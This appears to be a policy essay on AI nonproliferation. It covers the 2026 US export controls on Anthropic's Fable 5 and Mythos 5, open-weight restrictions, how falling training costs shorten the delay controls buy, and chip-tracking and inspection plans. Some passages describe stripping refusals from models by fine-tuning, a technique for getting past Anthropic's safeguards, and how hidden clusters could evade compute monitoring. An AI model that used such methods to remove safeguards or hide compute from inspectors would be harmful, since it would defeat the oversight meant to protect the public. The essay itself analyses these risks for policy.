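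Commerce relied on two legal provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Nobody had used these powers before to bar all foreigners from a product.

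It was legally unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But Fable 5's users see only its answers, not its weights or code. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had treated remote use of software as a service, not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that distillation makes access equivalent to a transfer, but finds it weak. The rules on deemed exports expressly exclude compiled code, even though programmers can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the government had exceeded its powers.

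On 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and access to Fable 5 returned the next day. In the letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

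Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reported that it blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists further commitments, including early government access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, quick warnings about serious ways around the safeguards, and staff and compute for joint research.

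The order probably kept little out of dangerous hands. In Anthropic's tests, every other model it tried could write the same exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary who runs export controls, told Congress that the order rested on the government's own risk assessment, according to S&P Global. He pointed to CAISI as the body that makes such assessments. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

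The episode still showed that a government could withdraw a frontier model from the whole world within hours by sending one letter to one company, which is faster than any tool nuclear inspectors have had. But the government could not withdraw the model from foreigners alone. With more notice, Anthropic might have checked identities as banks do. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that customers would then have to trace every internal tool and automated agent that passed requests to the model. The distillation campaigns suggest that determined users would still get through, since false accounts and resellers already defeat limits based on location.

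*Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries which see Washington cut off a leading model have good reason to build their own or find a less restrictive supplier. If a nonproliferation policy pushed allies into building frontier models, it would increase the number of builders, which it was meant to limit.

None of this could have worked on Kimi K3 after Moonshot published its weights. The copies run on other people's machines, so Moonshot cannot turn them off, and it has no list of who has them. A new safeguard would reach only users who chose to install it. American export rules also largely exempt software that is already widely available.

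### What happened to controls on encryption

The United States has tried before to control software exports. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption as a munition. Encryption scrambles messages so that only someone with the key can read them, and companies could generally export only products with 40-bit keys. A key of that length has about a trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Netscape therefore offered its web browser in a 128-bit version for Americans and a 40-bit version for everyone else. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the weaker version in eight days, using about 120 ordinary workstations.

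Strong encryption spread despite the export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released an encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, a format the export rules did not cover, and volunteers overseas later scanned a printed edition back into a computer. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that source code was speech and that the controls violated the First Amendment, but it later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case.

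By the time the US government relaxed its export controls on encryption in January 2000, foreign companies were selling strong encryption, American companies were losing customers, and online shopping depended on strong encryption. The new rules let companies export most commercial encryption after a review, and let anyone export public source code after notifying the government. The weak encryption made for export under the old rules was still a security risk in 2015, when researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to fall back on export-grade keys and then read the traffic.

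Frontier models are easier to control than encryption in one respect, because only a few companies can produce one and they can keep its weights to themselves. A competent programmer could write a strong encryption program from a published description and run it on a home computer, so the government never controlled the first copy. The encryption precedent applies much more closely after a developer publishes a model's weights. It may also apply in court, because the customer suing over Fable 5 has argued that the model and its outputs are informational material, which American sanctions law protects.

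### The case for and against restricting open weights

The main argument for restriction is that publication is permanent. The developer of a closed model can monitor its use, ban abusive customers, repair safeguards and withdraw the model. AISI points out that publishing the weights gives up all these options for good. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not help much, because a user with the weights can train the refusals away. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026), which opposes restriction, cites AISI's finding that this takes minutes and a few dozen examples.

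In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. Mozilla had published the fixes, but users had not yet received them.

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting open weights would move the risk elsewhere. He cites research showing that only 39 countries host public cloud regions and only 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so open weights are their main way to have one they control. Without that option, some users would depend on a few foreign companies, and others would turn to smuggled chips and informal suppliers that nobody oversees. His evidence of chip smuggling and of employees using banned chatbots shows that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion would cause more harm than open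 release.

He also observes that closed models have the same weakness. In a 2024 experiment, researchers used OpenAI's customisation service to remove GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards with ten examples and less than 20 cents. But OpenAI could change that service or close the account, while Moonshot has no such control over a copy of K3 on someone else's server.

Defenders benefit from open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous capabilities, replies that a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a ransomware gang can. The time defenders need to adapt therefore matters as much as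 which side has the better tools.

Advocates of openness also suspect the motives of the companies that want limits. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, said in Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that American developers would have little reason to lobby against open models unless they feared the competition. They probably do fear it, since K3 costs much less than their products. Publication is irreversible whatever the companies' motives, but their commercial interest is a good reason not to let them decide which models are too dangerous to publish.

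A narrower rule would restrict only models that testing shows to have a specific dangerous capability, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose for models with an expert virologist's skills. K3's release showed how governments could run such a test. Moonshot offered the model as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. In between, Britain's AISI and America's CAISI tested it, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it well below the newest frontier models at cyberattacks. If they had found the opposite, they would have had no power to stop the release.

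The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly leaves out open ones, and the strongest open models are Chinese. American companies already build products on these models, so a ban on publishing open models by the United States alone would mostly give Chinese developers more of that market. An effective limit would need China's agreement. China would have some reason to agree, since a model that could guide terrorists through making a pathogen would endanger it too.

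## Falling costs and how much time controls buy

A developer who can't copy a frontier model may only have to wait until training a similar one becomes cheap. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Part of the saving came from cheaper chips and the rest from greater algorithmic efficiency, which is how much capability a given amount of compute yields. Customs officers who can stop a chip at the border have little chance of stopping a better training method once someone has published it or taken it to a new employer.

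### How fast the requirement shrinks

Suppose a capability takes C₀ FLOP to train today, and algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g every year. After t years the same capability takes

C = C₀ ÷ gᵗ

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put g at about 6. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take

10²⁶ ÷ 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in two years, and would fall below 10²⁴ FLOP after about 2.6 years.

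A training run that now needs 32,000 H100s for 90 days would need about 890 for the same period in two years. The November 2026 US rule on data centres serving Chinese companies applies from about 760 H100s. If g stays at 6, a cluster just under that threshold could match today's 10²⁶ FLOP run in 90 days by early 2029.

The figure of 6 is much less certain than the arithmetic. Ho and colleagues used the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks to place every model on one capability scale. To estimate how much of each year's improvement came from larger training runs, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. On average, ten times the compute raised a Llama model's score by about 0.39 points. Frontier models were gaining about 0.3 points a year more than their extra compute could explain. A developer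 using the old methods would have needed about six times the compute to gain those 0.3 points.

The estimate is therefore only as reliable as the Llama comparison. Llama 2 alone implies a g of about 4 and Llama 3.1 a g of about 20, and the full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Following the models with the best algorithms instead of those with the highest scores gives a g of 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

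The table shows how much the delay depends on g. Its last column gives the delay, ln 10 ÷ ln g years, for a developer who has a tenth of the leader's compute but learns new methods as soon as the leader does.

| g | Compute after two years for a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today | Time until it takes less than 10²⁴ FLOP | Delay from having a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.2 years | 25 months |
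| 6 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.6 years | 15 months |
| 9 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.1 years | 13 months |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.5 years | 9 months |
| 50 | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 1.2 years | 7 months |

The delay grows only with the logarithm of the rival's compute disadvantage. Holding a rival to a hundredth of the leader's compute instead of a tenth would take far more enforcement but only double the delay. Secrecy helps more, since every month a leader keeps its methods to itself adds as much as a month of delay. If someone steals or publishes the model weights, the delay almost disappears.

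A single value of g is also a simplification, because many methods help large training runs more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In tiny runs of about 10¹⁵ FLOP, it was 6 times as efficient as the design it replaced, and at 10¹⁷ FLOP it was 28 times as efficient. Extrapolating to the scale at which researchers introduced it in 2017 gives a factor of 91. If newer methods do the same, the compute needed for a capability will fall more slowly once the capability comes within reach of small clusters, which would help anyone trying to keep it off those clusters.

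Followers may have their own advantage, though. A LessWrong post from December 2025, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggested a g of about 60 for developers reproducing an existing capability. One critic replied that a few models drove the result, notably Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods by using enormous amounts of compute. That is a fair objection to using 60 as a measure of scientific progress, but it is less reassuring for nonproliferation, because once one company has reached a capability inefficiently, others can soon reach it with much less compute.

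Cheaper chips lower the cost of training without changing the number of operations it takes. Pilz and colleagues reported that the computation a dollar buys on AI chips grew by a factor of 1.41 a year from 2006 to 2021, doubling about every two years. With a g of 6, the cost of a fixed capability would then fall by a factor of about 8.5 a year. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train in 2023, and at those rates matching it two years later would have cost about $1.4 million.

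The hardware trend may not have lasted. In 2026, Benjamin Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that compute prices might be rising, which would be expected if algorithms were improving faster than factories could supply chips. In any case, adding the old hardware trend has the same effect on cost as raising g from 6 to 8.5, a change well within the uncertainty about g.

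### What Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed

Developers usually keep their training compute secret. But on 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the company's models that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many considerably less. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some of these models had advanced the frontier and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

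Anthropic seems to have expected its models to grow faster. According to the programmer Simon Willison's blog, the company told the writer Ethan Mollick early in 2025 that Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger. GPT-4 had passed 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023. If the largest training runs had kept doubling every six months, they would have passed 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026.

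This complicates any agreement that relies on finding dangerous projects by their compute. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, one commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed and that a negotiated pause could not last as long. Another replied that Anthropic's statement covered only most of its models, so the strongest, Fable and Mythos, might have used more compute. He guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Fable 5 and a threefold gain in efficiency since then. On those guesses, training Fable 5 again would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and a cluster that could do that in three months would be hard to hide.

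McCandlish concluded that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP alone misses capable models, and said that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, although it expects the change to catch more of its own models than its competitors'. If g is 6, lowering a threshold tenfold makes up for 15 months of progress, after which regulators would have to lower it again to cover the same capabilities.

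OpenAI's disclosure concerned pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers judge pretraining by the model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed these figures for the AI evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They calculated that the loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since, 7.1 times as fast.

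That doesn't mean g has risen sevenfold, because loss falls when a developer trains a bigger model as well as when it finds better methods, and the published figures don't separate the two. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), offers a more mundane explanation: OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. This fits the record, since OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. He also mentions Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but the sample of code was small.

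Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Such indexes, which reflect both stages, show no sudden break in 2026, and METR's researchers have offered only a tentative explanation for the mismatch, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). So the disclosures don't settle the value of g, but they make the lowest estimates, near 1, very hard to believe.

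Limits on compute could slow g itself, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Halving research compute would cut that rate to about 73 percent of its original value (0.5^0.45). If g had been 6, g would fall to about 3.7, and a hundredfold drop in the compute needed for a capability would take 3.5 years instead of 2.6. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) builds a similar link into its forecasts. But to have this effect, the limit would have to apply to the companies making the discoveries. American export controls leave American laboratories free to keep improving their methods, and followers eventually learn many of those methods.

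### Followers catch up while leaders move on

Pilz and colleagues gave the standard reply to the claim that falling costs make controls pointless. Greater efficiency has an access effect, since more developers can afford a given capability, and a performance effect, since each developer gets more from the same budget. With a g of 6, a developer with 10²⁴ FLOP can do in two years what would take 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today, while one with 10²⁶ FLOP can do what would take 3.6 × 10²⁷. The smaller developer would then surpass many of today's models but still have only a hundredth of the larger developer's compute.

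Dangerous capabilities will therefore usually appear first at the largest developers. Governments can watch those few companies and prepare during what Pilz and colleagues call the "critical period", the time before others can reproduce a capability. The leading companies can also use their stronger models for defence, for instance to find software flaws before others can exploit them with weaker models.

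The lead shrinks where better performance stops being useful. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better one, and latecomers have caught up. A harmful skill could have a similar ceiling. If two models can both guide a novice through making a pathogen, the public may not be much safer because the more careful company owns the more capable one.

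Later evidence mostly supports the two effects. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Open-weight models have followed some months behind. Leaders have kept their advantage, as Pilz and colleagues expected, but they seem to owe less of it to the size of each training run. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some rivals probably already have enough chips but lack the methods, and leaked research could help them as much as a shipment of servers.

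A freeze on the size of training runs would also not stop models from improving. Ho and colleagues found that frontier models gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Better algorithms alone would have delivered about 0.3 points of that with no increase in compute, though the estimate ranges from 0.1 to 0.5. Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist have discussed limits based on loss, which better algorithms would not weaken in this way because loss measures the result of training instead of the compute used. Companies could respond by putting more work into reinforcement learning, which such a limit would not cover.

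### Centrifuges made enrichment cheaper too

The nuclear regime has faced falling enrichment costs for decades. The gaseous diffusion plants of the early Cold War pushed uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers and used roughly 2,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity for each separative work unit. Centrifuge plants, which came into commercial use in the 1970s, use about 50 kilowatt-hours.

A modern centrifuge plant uses 270,000 kilowatt-hours to do the 5,400 units of enrichment work needed for a bomb. Spread over a year, that is a steady 31 kilowatts, about the draw of three eight-chip AI servers. Iran put its Fordow plant inside a mountain, and Western governments exposed it in 2009 through intelligence work. A 10²⁶ FLOP training run takes about 4,000 servers, so for now frontier training is much harder to hide than enrichment. If g is 6 and the trend held down to so small a scale, the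 same run would need only three servers after about four years.

Cheaper enrichment helped some countries get the bomb. Pakistan made the uranium for its first weapons with centrifuges, and North Korea later built a centrifuge plant. But centrifuges are hard to manufacture, even though they are cheap to run, and supplier governments could restrict the special metals and parts. Those governments also had time, because electricity use per unit of enrichment fell fifty-fold over about thirty years, or about 12 percent a year. With a g of 6, AI developers would make a fifty-fold gain in a little over two years.

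Centrifuges made each unit of separative work cheaper, as better chips do for each FLOP, but physics still requires the same 5,400 units for the same quantity of bomb-grade uranium. In AI, better algorithms also reduce the number of operations needed for the same capability, so the cost falls for a second reason that doesn't apply to enrichment.

### The argument for resilience first

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argued against relying on delay. They were answering Thompson, who had concluded that AI's dangers might justify extraordinary government action. They accept that people will misuse AI. They consider an intervention more extraordinary the more it acts before any harm occurs, burdens companies instead of the people who do the harm, and bypasses the normal legislative process.

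Their first argument against nonproliferation is that controls can delay rivals by only months, because rivals can match the frontier that quickly. A government that wants a longer delay has to restrict open-weight models as well as chips, then access to hosted models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. They also argue that because nonproliferation "relies on a single chokepoint", one discovery that made training much cheaper could undo it.

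Kapoor and Narayanan would put the effort into resilience. They want experts to use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, and rewards for people who report software flaws. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks. Their main precedent is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with unusual inputs until something breaks. For years, fuzzers have been better than people at finding certain flaws. Anyone can download one, but they became mainly a tool for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do.

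The formula supports the point about escalation. To keep a fixed capability out of reach, regulators have to divide their threshold by g every year. With a g of 6, a limit of 760 H100s falls to about 127 after one year and 21 after two, which is low enough to cover university departments. American policy has moved in the predicted direction since May, with the June order on Fable 5 and the November rule on rented chips. But the government dropped the June order after 18 days, so escalation is at least reversible. Regulators could also leave the threshold where it is and follow the newest models, though they would then give up on controlling capabilities that have become cheap.

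Kapoor and Narayanan are less persuasive about the nuclear regime. They write that it did not need rebuilding every few years, yet governments added supplier controls after India's 1974 test and much stronger inspections after Iraq. They are right about the pace, though. Diplomats had about two decades between those failures, whereas an AI regime would face the equivalent of a new enrichment technology every couple of years.

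### What defenders could do with the time

A working control gives defenders a head start on each new capability, not just the first, so the benefit is greater than "a few months" suggests. The value of a head start depends on how long repairs take. A browser company can write a fix in days and get it to most users within weeks, though the attacks built from Firefox's fixes show that even weeks can matter. Six months would help much less at a hospital that replaces its equipment every ten years, or at a health ministry that needs a new vaccine.

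Kapoor and Narayanan concede part of this. They say restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run, and testing models before release could give defenders more time. They also call chip export controls a modest intervention. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what governments should do first and how far they should go.

A government can pursue both controls and resilience, as Hendrycks and colleagues propose. Export controls cost the government little, so the two policies compete more for political attention than for money. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about that competition, because a president can restrict a few companies by order, while resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, which Washington does badly. But their diagnosis also supports controls, because if American institutions are slow to repair their weaknesses, they need whatever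 extra time controls can give them. The government would waste that time if it had no programme to make those repairs.

Resilience offers less to someone who holds the successor view. Some defences could still work against systems not much more capable than the defenders. A DNA supplier can refuse an order from an AI agent as easily as one from a terrorist, and well-patched software would have made the Hugging Face break-in harder. But Pilz and colleagues doubt that defenders could use advanced models against a far stronger system if nobody can control those models. They add that careful developers may slow down and let others catch up, and that falling costs would eventually let someone careless build the system the leaders had refused to build.

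On that view, delay is meant to give researchers time to learn how to control such systems, so the leaders would have to stop as well. Suppose they all stopped at 10²⁶ FLOP while a cheater kept 320 H100s hidden. With a g of 6, the cheater could match them in a 90-day run after about 2.6 years. With 3,200 chips it would take 15 months. A pause might also slow the research that makes training cheaper, which would lengthen both times. But Plan A, a proposal that backslashN discusses, would shorten them by making new algorithms public. It assumes that inspectors would be watching every cluster large enough to exploit those algorithms. The safe length of a pause would then depend mostly on the size of the cluster a cheater could hide.

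## Inspecting AI development

A pause in AI development could safely last only until a cheater with hidden chips caught up, so somebody would have to look for those chips. No international body does that today. Interest in creating one grew in July 2026, when more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. Choussat and Khoja, who recount this in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), argue that human inspectors inside the companies could verify a slowdown without new technology.

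In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had published a stricter plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which drafts a treaty article by article. Both plans give inspectors roughly the same four tasks that nuclear inspectors have.

| Task | Evidence an AI inspector would use | What exists in December 2026 | What needs research |
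|---|---|---|---|
| Get chips and data centres declared | Owners' registers, with serial numbers | Makers' and exporters' own records, but no international register | Little; the obstacle is political |
| Count the chips | Site visits, sales records, signals from the chips | Nvidia's customer checks and location software | Signals that a rival government would trust |
| Check what they compute | Job logs, code, power use, network traffic, repeat runs | Companies' internal logs | Tamper-proof monitoring that also protects secrets |
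| Find hidden sites | Satellite images, electricity records, gaps in the chip accounts, informants | Intelligence agencies and a few outside researchers | Ways to find sites with about 1,000 chips or fewer |

### Checking where a chip is

Counting chips has advanced furthest, because export controls gave the US government and Nvidia a reason to work on it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States must use its free Fleet Intelligence software, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). The software checks whether chips are where they should be, using data about the servers and the time messages take to travel (*Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, EconoTimes, 2026).

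Travel time limits how far away a chip can be. A signal covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, and it has to go out and come back, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 400 km away. An answer from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A fast answer therefore shows that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves little, because a busy network also causes delays. The method can distinguish Malaysia from China, but it can't identify a specific building. It also works only if the answer comes from the right chip. Designers usually want the chip to prove its identity with a secret key stored in its hardware, so the check depends on how well that key is protected.

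Nvidia's software covers more than 100,000 chips, at most a few percent of the world's stock. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) that the company has not said when the requirement starts or whether it applies to equipment already installed. It adds that the tool is neither a built-in GPS device nor a remote off switch. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers to check that the chips are still there. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, it is creating the post of compliance chief, who will report to both the board and the chief executive, Jensen Huang. But the company that sells the chips still counts them. In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing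 Nvidia's chips. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) attributes this change to a business that never needed to know where its products ended up.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require some form of location check for exported AI chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: site inspections, company statements, or signals from the chip itself, which would be the strictest. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, which would have up to a year after the bill became law to impose one.

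Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, whereas nuclear inspectors also visit at random or at short notice. The objection is sound, although the Commerce Department could still require surprise visits.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's November announcement weakens the association's objection, at least for less demanding checks.

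By 9 December 2026 the bill was part of the House's final version of the annual defence bill, which Congress was on course to pass within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The chip bill would cover only chips that go abroad and, like nuclear safeguards, would put most of the burden on countries outside the leading group. An inspectorate that wanted to slow the leaders would need the same information about chips in American laboratories, which the bill would leave uncounted.

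### Looking for chips that nobody declared

After Iraq in 1991, nuclear inspectors could no longer assume that a state had declared everything. AI inspectors would start with the same problem, and with a simple sum:

chips to look for = chips made − chips declared − chips destroyed under supervision

Choussat and Khoja would get the first figure by auditing the main chip manufacturers. They would then compare sales records with the declared data centres and use satellite images and electricity data as an extra precaution. They are confident this would work because so few companies make the chips.

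That confidence is reasonable for chips that TSMC makes from now on, but less so for chips already in use. Nobody knows exactly how many chips smugglers have taken into China, and Nvidia struggled to find all the chips it had sold to Megaspeed. Chinese manufacturers answer to Beijing, so Washington would want other evidence that their records were complete. Beijing would have similar doubts about American records.

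Scher and colleagues insist on finding the chips that already exist, while some planners would rather track only new ones because the old ones will soon be a small share of the total. The danger of a hidden project depends on how many chips it has, not on its share of the world's supply.

How well the search works depends on the size of the site. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 chips is easy to find because of its bulk and power use, and that intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. They say it is unclear whether a site with 1,000 could be found, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 32,000 H100s, so inspectors would probably find the site. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period takes about 320, so it might escape detection. Intelligence agencies could therefore police a ceiling near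 the size of today's largest training runs much more easily than the far lower ceiling MIRI wants.

For smaller sites, the draft relies on governments to search their own territory. They could require owners to report their chips, check distributors' sales records, and interview technicians who build data centres, with foreign inspectors watching. Either the United States or China could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, a procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention. But AI inspectors would have no equivalent of nuclear inspectors' environmental sampling, because a warehouse that once held AI chips retains no trace of what they computed.

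### Early plans to verify training

Researchers first hoped to use the chips themselves for much of the inspecting. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a system in which chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights held in their memory. The developer would keep a record of the training run, and an inspector could rerun parts of the training to check whether the recorded steps produced weights with those fingerprints. The scheme also needed a register of chips, because inspectors can't check chips they don't know about.

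More ideas followed, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) brought many of them together as a "Compute Pause Button", drawing mainly on 2024 work by MIRI researchers. A chip might be limited to a set number of operations, or stop working unless its owner renewed a licence. It might also connect at high speed only to a fixed group of other chips, which would limit cluster size. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of these mechanisms are not ready, especially those that need hardware changes.

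A 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues estimated that it would take two to five years to develop chip mechanisms that could withstand a capable government acting in secret. Less secure versions might take months. Scher and colleagues, who cite this estimate, knew of no significant progress between the 2024 report and November 2025, so they thought the full two to five years still lay ahead. Manufacturers would then need time to build the new chips or modify old ones.

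Both recent designs therefore begin with inspectors on site, roughly as nuclear safeguards did. Cameras and sensors would be used for some of the work later.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition whose members agree to stop advancing towards superintelligence. A Coalition Technical Body would run the inspections, overseen by an Executive Council that would at first include only those two countries. Either country could veto the technical body's decisions. The body's director could tighten a rule immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

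The central rules depend on how much compute a training run uses.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports it in advance; American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

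These limits are low enough that the draft would have banned the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP. Many had published weights, and Scher and colleagues accept that nobody could stop people from using those models. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop developers from improving them much.

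Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They chose a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP because they think models trained with that much compute are safe with 2025 methods, and because it leaves some margin for better methods.

The draft also requires owners to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register every chip in them, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would stay in the register until inspectors certified its destruction. A private owner could keep a large data centre, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a shared building and use them remotely.

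The number 16 comes from the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip works on 8-bit numbers, at half its theoretical speed, which gives about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen chips would then need

- 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week, to reach the level that needs approval;
- 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach the ban.

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would fall under the rule by accident. But 16 chips is only about one-millionth of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and no register would be accurate enough to reveal one missing cluster of that size. Scher and colleagues expect this threshold to be hard to enforce, and chose it partly because a lower one would be even harder.

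Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. If they could not monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most AI chips, is a diplomatic problem because China regards it as a province and most countries do not recognise it as a state. Nuclear diplomats have solved a similar problem. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts IAEA inspections through an arrangement with the agency and the United States.

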